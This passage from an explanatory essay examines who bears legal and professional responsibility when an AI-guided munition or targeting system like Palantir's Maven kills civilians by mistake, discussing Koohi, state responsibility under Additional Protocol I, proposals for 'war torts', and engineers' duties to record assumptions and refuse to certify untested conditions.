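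Under *Koohi v. United States*, a US court could dismiss a claim against the companies that built the weapon. After the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, relatives of some of the passengers sued the US government and the companies that built the ship's Aegis system. A federal appeals court rejected both claims in 1992. A statute preserves the government's immunity for combat activities in time of war, and the court applied it even though Congress had not declared war. The court held that nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to people the armed forces attack in combat, even by mistake. Letting the families sue the makers of Aegis would have imposed that duty indirectly.

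On this reasoning, the makers of the munition owe the farmer no duty of care, even if they trained the classifier badly. *Koohi* binds only federal courts in the western states, and other countries have their own rules. But Human Rights Watch calls the combined immunities of the US military and its contractors "almost insurmountable". The US government is also immune from claims that arise in a foreign country, where most wars take place.

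### Palantir and the underlying data

The error could also have come from information the army supplied. If the software gave extra weight to objects near tank depots, and the lorry had been parked at a farm that an old army map listed as a depot, the manufacturer would blame the map.

After the Minab strike, a spokesperson for Palantir, the company behind the Maven targeting platform, said that Palantir "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", according to Bloomberg, as relayed in Torpey's *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (2026). The spokesperson added that nothing showed its software to be at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said that the government keeps primary responsibility for the quality of the information. Earlier in the war, a Palantir executive had told the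 BBC that "responsibility always remains with the military organization", according to International Business Times' *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War, Speeding 'Kill Chain'* (2026).

This is a reasonable account of who maintains a database. A software company cannot send someone to Minab to see whether a building is still a barracks. But officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg that some users had expected Maven to flag old or contradictory records, though it is unclear why they expected this. A supplier that does not check the data still has to make sure users know that nobody is checking it. In Matthias's terms, a manual passes control to the operator only if it describes what the machine will and won't do.

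After the strike, Palantir added features that look for inconsistencies and for facts that would disqualify a target. Torpey reports that they have already caught some anomalies. This suggests that such checks were feasible, but a later improvement does not prove that the earlier version was negligent, and American courts generally do not accept it as proof. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, rejects the report that personnel relied too much on Maven. He says the likely cause was human error but that people should wait for the final investigation, according to Asianet Newsable's *PLTR Stock At Record High*. A finding of human error would not by itself show who was responsible, since people also decided what Maven would check.

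### What the state owes

The family can blame the state without finding a guilty individual. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, and it must pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. A Hague Convention of 1907 contains nearly the same rule and binds the United States. Human Rights Watch accepts that the state could be held responsible fairly easily, but it wants individuals punished as well.

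State responsibility still requires a violation. If everyone took all feasible precautions and the munition hit the lorry anyway, the state can argue that the deaths were an accident and that it owes nothing. *Mistakes in War* (2024) examines when the law holds individuals and states responsible for such killings. One of its cases is a US drone strike in Kabul in August 2021, which the Pentagon called a "tragic mistake". The strike killed an aid worker and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

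A state can't claim ignorance as easily as an individual can, because it is responsible for what all its offices did. According to Torpey, an American analyst noticed changes at the Minab site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. The people who planned the strike never saw the analyst's remarks. None of the planners may have known enough to be guilty, yet the government already had the information. The same could happen with the munition if a tester noted that loaded lorries scored high and the note never reached the commander.

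Enforcing the state's duty is difficult. One state usually cannot sue another in an international court without the other's consent, and victims mostly depend on their own government to bring a claim. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1989 over the *Vincennes* shooting. They settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranian victims' families without admitting liability.

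In 2016, the law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed developing a law of "war torts", under which states would be responsible for serious violations of international humanitarian law. A tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer must compensate the victim. Crootof accepted that an autonomous weapon might sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, so that nobody would have committed a war crime. She thought a successful ban on such weapons was unlikely and perhaps harmful. She compared her proposal to the way accident law developed alongside the machines of the Industrial Revolution. She later extended the idea to civilian harm from lawful attacks.

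War torts would help the farmer's family, particularly under the later version, because they would not have to prove what any engineer or commander was thinking. But the compensation may be too low to change how states behave. If an army uses 20,000 munitions and makes ten wrong attacks, compensation of $3 million for each attack comes to $1,500 per munition. That adds 1.5% to the cost of a $100,000 weapon, which a rich state might simply pay. The state would still have to record its wrong attacks, though, and those records would give engineers the data they now lack.

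Human Rights Watch objects that no-fault compensation is not accountability, because it neither punishes nor condemns anyone. It is right about punishment, but that is no reason to deny payment to a victim's family. A state could pay for every wrong attack and still prosecute the people who ignored warnings.

### What engineers should do before anyone is hurt

Engineers have professional duties that don't depend on anyone proving a crime. The *Software Engineering Code of Ethics*, which two American computing societies adopted in the late 1990s, allows engineers to approve software only if they have a well-founded belief that it is safe, meets its specifications and passes appropriate tests. It also requires them to disclose dangers to the appropriate people. The 2018 code of one of those societies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), requires developers to reassess a system's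 risks often, or not deploy it, if nobody can reliably predict its future risks.

An engineer can record her assumptions, even though she cannot list the situations she has failed to imagine. Part of the record for the munition might look like this.

| Assumption | Evidence | What the army should do |
|---|---|---|
| Lorries look like those in the training images | 2,000 pictures, none with a tall load | Photograph local vehicles before launch |
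| The map of schools and hospitals is current | The army supplied it 14 months ago | Compare it with a recent picture |
| The failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 tests, all in open country | Not rely on this figure in towns |

The first row could lead someone to photograph the farms and notice loads such as a water tank with a pipe over the cab, though it doesn't predict them. The row also affects who is responsible later. Once the manufacturer passes the record on, the official who approves the munition for farmland knows about the missing pictures, and so does a commander who reads the manual. If the manufacturer keeps the record to itself, it may lose the *Boyle* defence, because it knew of a danger and did not warn the government. Company lawyers may therefore prefer a short record, so the army has good reason to require a full one in the contract.

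A record helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it, and the analyst's remarks about Minab did not. Investigators also need to reconstruct the decision. André Oboler, a legal academic quoted in AFCEA's *Autonomous Weapons Vs. Humanitarian Law Accountability*, considers it critical that people can audit how an automated system reached its decision. A munition that destroys itself on impact would have to transmit its images and scores beforehand, but jamming may prevent that.

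Reporting an untested condition may not be enough. On the evening before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature at any earlier launch. They could not prove that the rubber seals would fail at lower temperatures. Their managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart the next day, killing all seven people on board.

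An engineer who meets this kind of pressure can refuse to sign. She need not claim that the munition will fail in towns, only that nobody has tested it there. She can certify what the evidence supports, a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 in open country and daylight, and decline to certify anything wider. She may lose her job for refusing, and her employer may find someone else to sign. Professional codes give her little protection, because the ACM can expel a member but cannot stop a company from selling a weapon. An army could make refusal more effective by requiring a named engineer to sign for each set of operating limits, and by sending any refusal directly to the officials who approve the weapon.
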